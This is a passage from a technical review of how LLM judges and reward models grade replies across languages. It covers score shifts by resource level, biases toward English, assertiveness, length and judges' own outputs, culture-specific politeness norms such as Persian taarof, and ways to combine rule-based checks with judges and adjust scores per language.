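On a scale of 1 to 5, the four judges gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. Greek and Persian also scored near the top, and most Western European languages scored near the bottom. The pattern was stronger in the reward models. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores (rank correlation −0.81).

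"Lower-resource" is relative here, because the paper classifies all 23 languages as high- or middle-resource. Hindi is in the high group, and Swahili and Zulu are not included. Indonesian, from the middle group, scored about the same as English with the judges but near the bottom with the reward models. The writing system may matter as well as the amount of text, since most of the languages with low scores use the Latin alphabet.

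The team used a translated judge prompt for each language. Mehrabi and colleagues found that translating the prompt can by itself move a judge's average by more than a point, so some of the half-point difference may come from the prompt rather than the reply. The prompt can't explain all of the difference, though, because the reward models had no prompt.

Zhou and colleagues say that professional human translators translated the replies in their dataset, but Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, describe the dataset as machine-translated and warn that mistranslations and awkward phrasing can affect a judge. If they are right, the replies were less alike across languages than the comparison requires.

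### What half a point does at the pass mark

Suppose a judge gives a good English reply 4.0 and a weak one 2.8, and scores the same replies half a point higher in Hindi, at 4.5 and 3.3. The judge ranks the better reply first in both languages. But if the pass mark is 3, the weak reply fails in English and passes in Hindi.

Researchers often validate a judge by counting how often it prefers the better of two replies. This test can't detect a shift in scores that affects both replies equally, so a judge can do very well on it and still apply a different standard in each language.

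The effect of a score shift on the acceptance rate depends on the pass mark. Suppose scores follow a bell curve that sits half a standard deviation higher for Hindi than for English. A pass mark that accepts 50% of English replies then accepts 69% of Hindi ones, while one that accepts 95% of English replies accepts 98% of Hindi ones. The gap is widest when the pass mark is near the middle of the curves, because many replies score close to it.

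Zhou and colleagues set their pass mark at the median score, where a shift in scores has nearly its greatest effect on the pass rate. They report a gap of 43 percentage points between the most and least accepted of 23 languages, based on reward models grading a difficult set of chat replies. That gap is much larger than most evaluators of style would see, but scores do shift with language. One reward model accepted 23% of English replies on safety topics and 67% of Ukrainian ones, although it picked the better reply 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

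One of those safety items asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better reply challenges the assumption and the worse one accepts it. The reward model ranked the two replies correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse reply −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, and only the Ukrainian version passed.

Only one of the eight evaluators averaged above 90% ranking accuracy on the chat and safety items, though the paper's abstract puts their accuracy above that level. One reward model chose the better Hebrew chat reply only 56% of the time. The paper's main argument still holds, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%.

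The LLM judges in a follow-up test had smaller gaps than the worst of the reward models. GPT-4.1 mini had gaps of 14 points on difficult chat replies and 20 on safety, and Qwen3-32B had gaps of 30 and 33. GPT-4.1 mini was the smaller version of a 2025 model, and both judges are now far behind the best, so Zhou and colleagues overstate their standing by calling them "frontier" judges. Related studies used some newer models, but DeepSeek V4 Flash judged only pairs of answers, and GPT-5.1 judged pairs in one study and only Finnish conversations in another. None of these studies measures score shifts in a current flagship model, so the size of the problem today is unknown.

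For style and tone, a downward shift matters more than an upward one, because strong models already pass about 95% of such instructions in English. With the same bell curve, an upward shift of half a standard deviation would add only three percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. A downward shift of the same size would cut the pass rate to 87%, and readers would probably take that for a weakness of the model. Evaluators can subtract each language's average shift once they know it.

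### Do judges score higher when they are unsure?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that an uncertain judge applies a looser standard, which would explain why it scores more generously in a language it handles less well. They measured uncertainty as surprise, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The replies were supposed to mean the same thing in every language, so any difference in surprise should come from the language.

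The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages whose text was less predictable to them. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the four models combined, but it ranged from 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models, and the lowest of these could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that uncertainty is linked to the shift but can't fully account for it. Even once a reply's surprise was known, knowing its language helped to predict its score in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and type of task, which should not happen if uncertainty explained the whole shift. Under that explanation, more surprising texts should also score higher within a single language. They generally did on mathematics and programming, but on chat they tended to score lower for three of the four reward models.

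Even the link between surprise and scores is less certain than it looks. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they split Hebrew or Hindi into many more tokens than English. The researchers added up the surprise over a whole reply instead of averaging it per token. They argue that an average would hide the effect, because an unfamiliar language produces both more surprise and more tokens. But they also found that surprise per token is about the same across languages, so the total mostly reflects the number of tokens. The high-scoring languages might just be the ones that the model splits into more tokens.

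The published values per token, around 33, also look wrong. Guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would give a value of about 12, and a real language model's value should be much lower.

In another test, which doesn't use tokens, they had two LLM judges grade each reply five times and measured how much the five judgments differed. Languages with more disagreement again had higher average scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. This is better evidence that uncertainty is related to the shift.

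A simpler explanation is that judges miss faults in languages they handle less well. All the scores in this study are for the worse reply in each pair. If a judge misses a fault in the Hindi version, the Hindi score will be too high.

### Why studies disagree about the direction

*Fairness or Fluency?* cites four earlier papers, including the one by Fu and Liu, as evidence of the opposite pattern, in which judges give lower scores in low-resource languages. MaXIFE's judge was also stricter than human raters, and the gap was slightly larger in Malay and Zulu than in English.

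Son and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results, because they had judges grade good and bad texts in the same study. They used reading-comprehension tests that people had translated into 122 languages. In the good version, the passage, question and answers belonged together. In the bad version, they came from different tests and didn't make sense together. As the resource level of the language fell, judges gave the good versions lower scores and the bad versions higher ones.

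Some individual scores changed sharply with the language. Prometheus 2, an open model built for judging, gave one good test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with the explanation that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a nonsensical test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where its feedback praised how well the passage supported the question.

Son and colleagues summarize this with an index. For each language, they take the gap between the average scores of good and bad texts and divide it by the largest gap in any language. The index is the average of these ratios. Gaps of 4 points in English, 3 in Hindi and 2 in Amharic would give (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. The commercial judges they tested, all now old, scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models struggled to pass 0.6.

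The direction of a shift may therefore depend on the quality of the texts:

| Study | What the judges graded | Quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | the same tests in 122 languages | half good, half nonsense | good texts lower, bad texts higher in low-resource languages |
| Zhou and colleagues | the same replies in 23 languages | the worse reply of each pair | higher in lower-resource languages |
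| Fu and Liu | five tasks, each with the same answers in several languages | all correct | inconsistent; any mistake lowers the score |
| Liu and colleagues | models' own responses in three languages | mostly compliant | lower than human scores, most of all in Zulu |

When every answer is correct, a judge's mistakes can only lower its scores. When the answers are flawed, most mistakes will raise them. (The main results from Fu and Liu don't show which languages scored lower, so their paper is weak support for either direction.)

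This explanation fits all four studies, but if judges missed many more faults in Hindi, they should also have been clearly worse at picking the better reply. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 was only slightly worse, picking the better chat reply 91% of the time in Hindi and 93% in English. Judges may therefore be more lenient in Hindi in general, as well as slightly worse at noticing faults.

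The researchers could test this by publishing average scores for the better replies, which they left out because they cluster near the top of the scale. If those scores also rise in Hindi, the judges are more lenient in general, but if they fall, the judges are just less able to tell good replies from bad ones. In the second case, a benchmark of tone would underrate strong models and overrate weak ones in low-resource languages.

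### English against another language

A judge that compares two answers in different languages can also favour one of the languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on about 11,500 knowledge questions in 15 languages. Each judge had to choose between a correct answer in one language and a wrong answer in another.

The researchers measured preference for English by comparing a judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English with its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. For example, a judge might pick the correct answer 90% of the time when it is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili. That 20-point difference suggests the judge favours English answers whether or not they are right.

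When the question was in English, most of the judges tended to prefer English answers, although the prompt told them to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse still nearly always preferred English, while M-Prometheus, a model built for judging in many languages, nearly always preferred the language of the question.

Yin found no general preference for English over Chinese. Four judges compared a correct English answer with its Chinese translation and could call a tie, which they did between 82% and 98% of the time. When they chose, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Chinese in 15% of comparisons and English in less than 3%.

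These results conflict less than they seem to. A forced choice reveals slight preferences that a tie would hide. The options also differed in meaning in only one of the studies, and Chinese is a high-resource language. A test that paired English with Yoruba and allowed ties would be more informative.

Judges might favour English simply because they find English text more predictable. *Fairness or Fluency?* examined this in detail for M-Prometheus. Predictability explained some of the judge's choices, but the languages of the two answers helped explain them even after accounting for predictability, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

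They also found that when both answers were in the same language, judges were more accurate in English than in other languages, and the difference was larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics. This result probably matters more for tone, because humour and politeness depend on culture at least as much as business studies does.

A judge's preference for English has no direct effect on MaXIFE or XIFBench, because their judges never compare two responses. It could matter more in training, because a chatbot trained on the choices of a judge that tends to prefer English replies may learn to answer Swahili questions in English.

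### Translating a joke

These tests mostly used chat replies, safety questions, summaries and knowledge questions. None of the studies asked judges whether translations of the same reply had the tone a user requested.

The method itself is also poorly suited to tone because it assumes that translation preserves whatever the judge is grading. That is reasonable for the answer to a sum, but a pun may be funny in English and meaningless in Malay. A judge that passes the English version and fails the Malay one would then look inconsistent, even though both verdicts are right. A French translator has to choose between *tu* and *vous* even when the English is neutral, so the translation can be more or less formal than the original.

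A fair test of tone would need native speakers. They could rate the original and the translation on the same scale as the judge. If they score the English version 20 points funnier than the Malay one and the judge scores it 30 points funnier, only the extra 10 points are a score shift. Researchers could also ask native speakers to write replies in their own language, some with the right tone and some that narrowly miss it, and compare the judge's error rates across languages. This would avoid translation, but the replies would have to be about equally difficult to judge in each language.

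### Does style suffer in low-resource languages?

XIFBench and MaXIFE seem to disagree about style. XIFBench found that style suffered most when models worked in low-resource languages. MaXIFE found that style and tone held up well, and that the main weaknesses were punctuation and repetition.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the instructions. A model can satisfy MaXIFE's blunt instructions by exaggerating, while XIFBench includes subtler requests, such as conveying a sense of scepticism, that are harder to follow and to judge.

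Translation may also have lowered XIFBench's style scores. The models received machine-translated instructions, while the judge used the English questions. If "a sense of scepticism" became something closer to "doubt" in Swahili, a model could follow the Swahili instruction and still fail. A limit of three sentences is much less likely to change in translation. MaXIFE used human translators, and its judge gives 0.7 for partial success in the Loose Score, so near misses lower that score less.

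XIFBench compares style with format and numerical limits, and one judge grades all three. MaXIFE compares it with punctuation and repetition, which programs grade. Style may look strong in MaXIFE partly because these programs wrongly fail correct responses in some languages.

Neither set of results can separate the model's performance from the judge's errors. A benchmark reports how many responses the judge accepted, and very different situations can produce similar scores. Suppose 95 of 100 Zulu responses are properly sarcastic, but the judge misses dry humour and accepts only 81 of them, along with two of the five failures. The benchmark reports 83%, and the model seems to have a problem with Zulu. If instead only 70 responses are sarcastic, and the judge accepts 66 of those and 24 of the 30 failures, the benchmark reports 90%, and the model seems to handle sarcasm in Zulu well.

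MaXIFE's small human check suggests that most of the drop in judge scores from English to Zulu was real, if the English and Zulu samples were equally difficult. The judge's average for the five models was 20.6 points lower in Zulu than in English, and the human raters' average was 18.5 points lower. This also makes the disagreement with XIFBench look smaller, because it is hard to say that scores on instructions that need a judge held up when they fell by 18.5 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, did especially badly in Zulu and accounts for part of the fall, so the stronger models' scores may have fallen much less.

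## How judges favour certain tones and kinds of writing

A judge's verdict can depend on how a reply is written even when the language stays the same. "The capital is Paris" and "I think the capital is probably Paris" give the same answer, and a judge that prefers the first for its confidence has graded wording instead of accuracy. Such bias is harder to tell apart from correct grading when the judge is checking a tone instruction, because it is then supposed to grade how the reply is written. Some of these biases matter only when a judge compares two replies, while others can turn a yes into a no when it grades one reply alone.

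### Confident and hedged answers

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each answer had an assertive version and a hedged one with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably". The only judge was GPT-4o mini, which was also given a reference answer.

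When both answers were correct and differed only in style, the judge chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. It called a tie in the other four, all in Hindi. Its instructions were to pick the more correct answer or call a tie, so it should have called a tie every time.

Correctness still outweighed tone. When the hedged answer was right and the assertive one wrong, the judge chose the hedged answer in 1,277 of 1,280 cases. When both were wrong, it called a tie 1,134 times, which shows that it could call ties. The difference may arise because a plain statement looks more like the reference answer than a hedged one does. Datta and Baitalik accept that this is possible and don't claim that judges dislike hedging in general.

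Another apparent bias, this one against hedged answers, came from bad translation and disappeared when the researchers audited the benchmark. In a pilot with just five questions, the judge graded answers one at a time and accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). Some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers rewrote the templates and added quality checks, the judge accepted 99.8% of correct assertive answers and 99.9% of correct hedged ones. Seven of the ten errors left in the full benchmark came from an answer key that counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

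On this evidence, the judge's preference for assertiveness affects comparisons but not yes/no verdicts, at least about facts. Its effect on yes/no verdicts about tone is unknown, because nobody asked the judge whether an answer was suitably modest. When comparing two polite refusals, the judge might well choose the blunter one.

Comparison can still be a useful method. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how native-like responses sound in 47 language varieties, treats tone and locally appropriate tone as separate qualities. It found that judges did significantly better when they saw two responses together. Seeing both probably helps a judge notice real differences, but may also lead it to exaggerate trivial ones.

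### Emails by learners of Japanese

Judges also react to signs that a writer is not a native speaker. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used emails in which learners asked for a recommendation letter, asked for a deadline extension or declined a request. Native speakers had rewritten the same emails. Each of 1,536 native Japanese raters read one email, with no information about the writer, and rated the writer from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. These formed three scores:

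- **Fluency:** fluent, clear, precise
- **Status:** intelligent, competent, educated
- **Solidarity:** approachable, trustworthy, considerate

Six LLM judges rated the emails on the same scales. All six gave the learners lower scores on all three, as the native raters did. The table shows how many points the learners lost:

| Score | Native raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.11 | 0.95 |
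| Status | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Solidarity | 0.49 | about 0.22 |

(The last figure follows from the reported difference between GPT-5.4's status and solidarity gaps.) Every judge understated the solidarity gap. The closest was PLaMo Prime 2.1, a model specialised in Japanese, at 0.38. Orita and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the form of the text, while people's sense of warmth also depends on whether they see the writer as a member of their own group.

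The judges also gave different scores to learners with different first languages (English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish). The differences were significant in 17 of the 18 combinations of judge and score, but in none of the human scores. They may reflect differences in how the groups wrote rather than national stereotypes in the judges. The human test was also less sensitive, because each person rated only one email and differences in strictness added noise, while each judge rated the whole set. The lowest human p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold, so native raters may have made small distinctions too.

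The judges' written explanations rarely revealed the status gap. At most 11% mentioned competence, even though the judges rated learners as less competent. In *PRIMEAPE*, which compares twelve judges with human labels in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that an explanation can also match a judge's verdict without any hint that the verdict is wrong. They showed people only a judge's explanation and asked which response it favoured. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers identified the judge's choice from 87% of explanations and the human choice from 2%.

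### When the human raters are biased

Researchers usually call a judge accurate when it agrees with people. By that standard, a judge that rated the learners and the native writers as equally intelligent would be less accurate than GPT-5.4. It would also be fairer, because the emails had the same content and mistakes in a foreign language are weak evidence of a writer's intelligence.

A lower score for fluency, by contrast, may be correct, because the learners' emails probably were less fluent. Whether a lower score for warmth is correct depends on the goal. If a company wants its emails to strike Japanese customers as warm, the customers' reactions are the right standard, even if they are unfair. If the instruction was only to write in a warm tone, a kind message with grammatical mistakes has followed it.

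Both people and judges showed this bias when rating one email at a time, so it can distort a yes/no verdict on tone. As with score shifts between languages, half a point can decide whether a borderline response passes. The risk seems greatest in languages that models write badly, where their text may resemble a learner's. If a judge marks down clumsy Zulu for lacking warmth, the benchmark will report a grammar problem as a tone problem. Comparing the judge with native speakers might not expose the error, since the Japanese raters lowered their warmth scores even more than the judges did.

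### Polite in English, rude in Persian

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is a polite reply by English standards. In Iran, the offer is usually a courtesy, and good manners require the passenger to insist on paying. Iranians call this system of ritual politeness *taarof*. A judge applying English norms would pass a reply that accepts the free ride, and might mark down one that insists on paying because it rejects a kind offer.

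*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested models on 450 role-play scenarios from Iranian life. In the scenarios that called for taarof, a Persian politeness norm, only 41.7% of Llama 3's responses met Persian expectations, but a general politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the same responses polite or somewhat polite. At least 42.8% of the responses passed as polite while breaking the Persian norm. This is close to a direct test of the problem, but the grader was a trained classifier, and an LLM judge might have done better.

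An LLM judge did well once its prompt described the norm. For the main results, GPT-4 received a description of the expected behaviour and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each response met it. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of 50 sampled responses. About half of all responses passed, so kappa would be roughly 0.88.

GPT-4 may not have known the norm without the description. When scenarios were given in English, none of the five tested models did what Persian etiquette required more than 42% of the time, about the same rate as the non-Iranian participants. GPT-4o improved by 33 percentage points with Persian prompts. These figures are about how models write, not how they judge, but they suggest that English grading questions could be a poor choice for politeness, even if they are a reasonable default elsewhere.

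A fixed rule such as "refuse first" wouldn't solve the problem either. In one scenario, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, and the chief executive could seem disrespectful by declining it. Native speakers matched the written expectation in only 81.8% of the scenarios that called for taarof, so some apparent mistakes may be acceptable replies.

Replies can get formality wrong in similar ways. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, explain that Japanese has respectful forms for other people's actions and humble forms for the speaker's own. Using them wrongly can be rude. A reply that uses a humble form for a customer's action could pass a check on polite sentence endings, and perhaps score well with a judge that rates only how formal it looks.

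Preferences can differ even between neighbouring countries. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) had nine native speakers of Chinese and three of Japanese rank replies in their own language from three systems. The replies covered ten matched situations, such as messages to professors or colleagues. The two groups preferred the same system in five situations, compared with the three or four expected by chance. They mostly agreed about how replies should handle facts and commitments, but differed over brevity and how much to explain. These results are only suggestive, because there were just three Japanese raters and the replies also differed in wording.

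Standards of politeness also vary within English. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) notes that "please" is a routine sign of politeness in British English, while Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other.

There is less direct evidence on LLM judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a 2024 study by Watts and colleagues in which judges agreed less with people about responses with culturally specific nuances. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found gaps of more than 5% between judge and human labels in six of ten languages. It also reports that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers avoid direct refusals because they consider them impolite. But the labels were about safety, so the gaps don't show that judges misread politeness.

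The grading criteria can themselves be biased. *Not What, But How* (2026) used a judge to check whether responses followed well-known principles of conversation, which favour clear and direct speech. It warns that such a check can count a locally appropriate hedge or indirect answer as a violation. Unlike the preference for assertiveness, this problem directly affects yes/no verdicts, because the judge is applying the wrong standard of politeness.

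### Text that sounds translated

Native speakers often notice when a text follows the patterns of another language, as the Estonian raters did with *Harald siin*, but LLM judges may not mark it down. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested GPT-4o in 30 languages, ten from each of three resource levels. The judge chose between a human-written text and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. Every pair appeared in both orders, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted. GPT-4o rarely favoured the machine-translated version in high-resource languages but did so much more often in low-resource ones.

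Zhang and colleagues call this a systematic preference for translated text, but their measure can't distinguish a preference from guessing. They count the share of consistent verdicts that favour the machine version, and a judge choosing at random would score about 50%. A rise towards 50% in low-resource languages could therefore mean only that the judge couldn't tell the texts apart. In one of their tests, a judge trained in the ordinary way scored 24.7%, so it still favoured the human text in about three-quarters of those verdicts.

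In most of these languages, the human texts were also translations from English that people made for Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset. The test therefore compared careful human translation with machine translation, which isn't quite the same as comparing native with translated prose.

The researchers propose two causes, though their evidence for both is correlational. Judges tended to favour texts whose internal representation in the model was closer to that of English, and texts that were easier to predict from an English translation. The researchers then trained a judge to separate these signals from the ones it used for grading, which cut the share of verdicts favouring machine text from 24.7% to 8.3%.

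The experiment only compared pairs of texts, so it did not test yes/no verdicts. A yes/no verdict on sarcasm should be fairly reliable as long as the sarcasm survives translation. Verdicts on whether a reply follows an instruction to sound casual or natural are more prone to error, because a judge that fails to notice translated phrasing could pass a reply that native readers find stiff.

### Longer replies

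Judges often prefer longer responses, but so do people, and a longer response may be better. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore measured how much more often judges preferred the longer response than human annotators did. The table averages over relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The last column leaves out three weak judges that often failed to give a usable verdict.

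| Language | Humans prefer longer | Judges prefer longer | Difference, nine better judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +8.2 |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +9.7 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +10.8 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +10.7 |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +5.2 |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | +0.4 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | +0.5 |

Across all twelve judges, the excess was largest for naturalness (6.5 points), the criterion closest to style, and smallest for relevance (1.4). For overall quality, the excess was close to zero when the responses were similar in length and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

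The differences between languages are less certain, because a single annotator labelled each comparison and a colleague then reviewed it. The French annotators rated naturalness a tie in 95.1% of comparisons, and the Hindi annotators in 2.5%. French and Hindi responses can't plausibly differ that much, so the annotators must have understood the question differently. The small excess in Hindi may be due more to those annotators' taste for long answers than to the judges.

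Judges called ties far less often than people did. When an annotator saw a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. Judges seem to use length, like assertiveness, partly to choose between responses that are about equally good.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) made the longer answer worse, so that preferring it could not be a matter of taste. The program repeated sentences from a good answer and asked a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between the original and the padded copy. The judge chose the padded copy in 7.5% of English comparisons, 17.5% of Arabic and Swahili ones, and 25% of Hindi ones. Each language had only 40 comparisons, built from ten original answers, so these percentages amount to 3, 7, 7 and 10 choices, and the gap between English and Hindi could easily be chance.

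None of this shows that length changes a yes/no verdict on tone, but judges' scores for single responses can rise with length. On one set of preference data, ratings from the ordinary judge in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.55 with length, though some of that may be because the longer answers were better. Length would matter most for instructions to be curt or playful in a few words, where extra text is a fault. It would matter less for a request for three jokes, where a longer reply has more room for them.

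### A judge's own writing

Self-preference means a judge favours its own responses, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more a judge favoured such responses than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed self-preference, ranging from 5.2 to 11.0 points. Self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness.

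The results for English are separate, and those for the other six languages are pooled. Across those six languages, GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured those of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. Llama 3.3 slightly disfavoured its own responses.

A preference for length may explain part of GPT-4o mini's figure. It wrote the longest responses on average in all six languages and had the strongest preference for length of the twelve judges. This can't explain Claude's figure, because Claude's responses were among the shortest.

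Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested yes/no verdicts for self-preference. They had twelve judges grade English responses to IFEval, where programs determine the correct verdicts. Among the responses that failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own responses with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

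Eleven of the twelve judges were more lenient with themselves on average, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen3 235B, which passed its own failures 30% more often, and Gemma 3 27B, which did so 8% more often. GPT-5 passed its own failures 47% more often, but it made so few such errors that the true value could be anywhere from half as often to two and a half times as often. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two responses.

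Judges seem to favour their own outputs more when the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more of this self-preference in questions about communication than in questions about accuracy. GPT-5 gave itself about four extra points out of 100. The study measured self-preference against the majority verdict of five other models, not people, and didn't break down the results by language.

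Self-preference can therefore bias yes/no verdicts on tone as well as comparisons, though its size and even its direction depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed none in either test, and the older Claude in MaXIFE overrated its own output only in English. Because no standard correction exists, a tone benchmark is safer with a judge from outside the model families it ranks.

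## Combining and correcting rules, judges and human raters

Rules and judges often make different mistakes. A keyword search can miss an irregular plural that a judge would recognise, and a judge can overlook a wrong verb ending that a simple list would catch. Evaluators can therefore use both on the same constraint. They can also correct the scores for a judge's errors, but only if native speakers have labelled enough responses to show what those errors are.

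### Three ways to combine a rule and a judge

The simplest arrangement is to send each constraint to one grader, as MaXIFE and ComplexIF do. This takes few resources and is easy to interpret, but no second grader checks the verdict, so any mistake stays in the score.

The other two arrangements use both graders on the same constraint. In screening, a rule runs first and the judge grades only the responses that pass, as LoCar does for Korean verb endings. A bad response has to pass both graders, but a good response that the rule wrongly fails never reaches the judge.

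In an appeal, the judge reviews only the responses that the rule rejected. This recovers good responses, but it doesn't catch bad ones that the rule accepted, and the judge may wrongly accept some that the rule correctly rejected.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses follow an instruction. The rule passes 90% of these good responses and 20% of the bad ones, while the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If the two graders' mistakes are unrelated, these invented figures give the following results:

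| Arrangement | Good responses failed | Bad responses passed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 80 | 40 | 76% |
| Judge alone | 40 | 80 | 84% |
| Screening | 116 | 16 | 70% |
| Appeal | 4 | 104 | 90% |

The true pass rate is 80%, but the same two graders give 70% or 90% depending on their order. With an appeal, the judge also reads fewer responses here, 240 instead of 760.

The better order depends on whether the rule's passes or its fails are more reliable. A rule that fails a Korean response for using the polite ending *-yo* when casual speech was required is nearly always right, so screening makes sense. A keyword search is more reliable when it finds the word than when it doesn't, which favours allowing an appeal against its fails. The best order for the same instruction can also differ between languages, since a search for a noun will miss far more correct uses in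 Zulu than in Chinese.

### IFMTBench: an appeal for inflected words

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an appeal to check vocabulary in translations. The benchmark tests whether models follow extra instructions when they translate between Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. A request might be to translate a web page into Japanese, leave the HTML intact, use the company's glossary and sound formal. Of the 7,344 items, 4,506 have one extra instruction and 2,838 have two or three.

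| Constraint | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary terms | text search, then a judge if the search fails | 0 or 1 |
| Data structure, layout, untranslated code and code tags | programs | 0 or 1 |
| Style; use of background information | judge with a rubric | 0 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 |

The glossary check has three steps:

1. A program searches the translation for every required term. If it finds them all, the translation scores 1.
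2. If a term is missing, a fallback judge receives the instruction, the translation and a reference translation.
3. The judge gives 1 if the required terms are there in a natural grammatical form. It gives 0 if the translation leaves a term out, replaces it with a synonym or badly damages the grammar to fit it in.

Suppose the glossary requires *Vertrag* as the German for "contract". A plain search for *Vertrag* would miss the plural, *Verträge*, but the judge can correct that. The search accepts the ungrammatical *zwei Vertrag* ("two contract") because it contains the exact term, so the judge never applies its rule about damaged grammar. A translation that uses *Vertrag* once and a different word in the next five sentences would probably pass too.

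The seven languages are a fairly easy test of this method. Chinese and Japanese nouns do not change form, and Korean adds particles after the noun, so a plain search will find most correct uses. Zulu nouns change at the start, so many more translations would go to the judge, which would probably also be less reliable. Sun and colleagues list languages with more varied word forms as future work.

The judge scores style and background separately in a single call. The top style score is for a distinct and consistent tone, and a 4 allows one or two generic word choices. A translation that ignores the requested style and sounds like ordinary machine translation gets a 2, while a zero requires both the wrong style and a further fault such as chatty filler. If the conversion divides by five, a model that ignored every style instruction would still score 40% on style-only items.

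An item's score is the average of the judge's rubric scores multiplied by each of the 0-or-1 scores. If the glossary and HTML are correct and the style gets 4 out of 5, the item scores 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the HTML is broken, the item scores 0, although a plain average of the three scores would be 0.6. Sun and colleagues argue that a broken file is useless however well it reads, and that a model trained on plain averages could learn to make up for broken files with good style.

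That is sensible for commercial translation, but it makes the total a poor measure of tone. One missed glossary term cancels a perfect score for formality, and so does one mistake by the fallback judge. Multiplication also makes weak models look much worse on combined instructions. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5 0.8B, fell from 41% on single constraints to 7% on combinations. Multiplication alone would explain part of that drop, because a model that met each of two constraints 41% of the time would meet both only 17% of the time, even if combining them made neither one harder.

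Sun and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, as the judge and report no comparison with human raters for either of the judge's two tasks. They say their design needs no calibration for each language. This is reasonable for checking HTML tags, which work the same way in every language, but not for grading formality, which varies between languages. Their one safeguard is to discard a score if the judge misidentifies the type of constraint it is grading. This can catch a misread instruction, but it can't catch a judge mistaking stiff Korean for polite Korean.

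### Adjusting scores for each language

If a grader consistently scores one language higher than another, evaluators can subtract the difference. Zhou and colleagues tried this on their four reward models. For each language, they calculated the average score minus the average across all languages, then subtracted this offset from every score in that language. This is equivalent to giving each language its own pass mark.

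With the correction, the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted languages fell from an average of 33.4 percentage points to 11.6. The average reduction across the 16 combinations of model and task was 60.9%. The correction was not tested on LLM judges.

Subtracting each language's own average score always leaves the averages equal, whatever the data. The researchers also report that their correction removed 100% of the variation in average scores between languages, but this doesn't support their conclusion that a single number captures those differences perfectly. The acceptance rates do test the correction, though they may make it look slightly better than it is, since the researchers seem to have calculated the offsets from the same scores they then corrected.

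Some of the remaining gap comes from scores being more spread out in some languages than in others. After the correction, the standard deviation was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If the scores follow bell curves, only 10% of Persian replies would meet a pass mark that 16% of English replies meet. Another part of the gap comes from individual replies that score unusually high or low in particular languages. This accounts for about 19% of the variation in the corrected scores, and a single offset per language can't fix it.

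An offset is only fair if the responses are equally good in every language. In MaXIFE, human raters confirmed most of the gap between English and Zulu, so subtracting the whole gap in the judge's scores would correct an error of about two points but also hide a real weakness in the models. Offsets calculated from translated replies avoid this problem for facts, but they can be wrong for tone because translation can change it.

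The correction also requires knowing each response's language, and automatic language identification is unreliable on mixed-language text. The correction can't be applied directly to yes/no verdicts because they have no score to shift.

### Panels of judges

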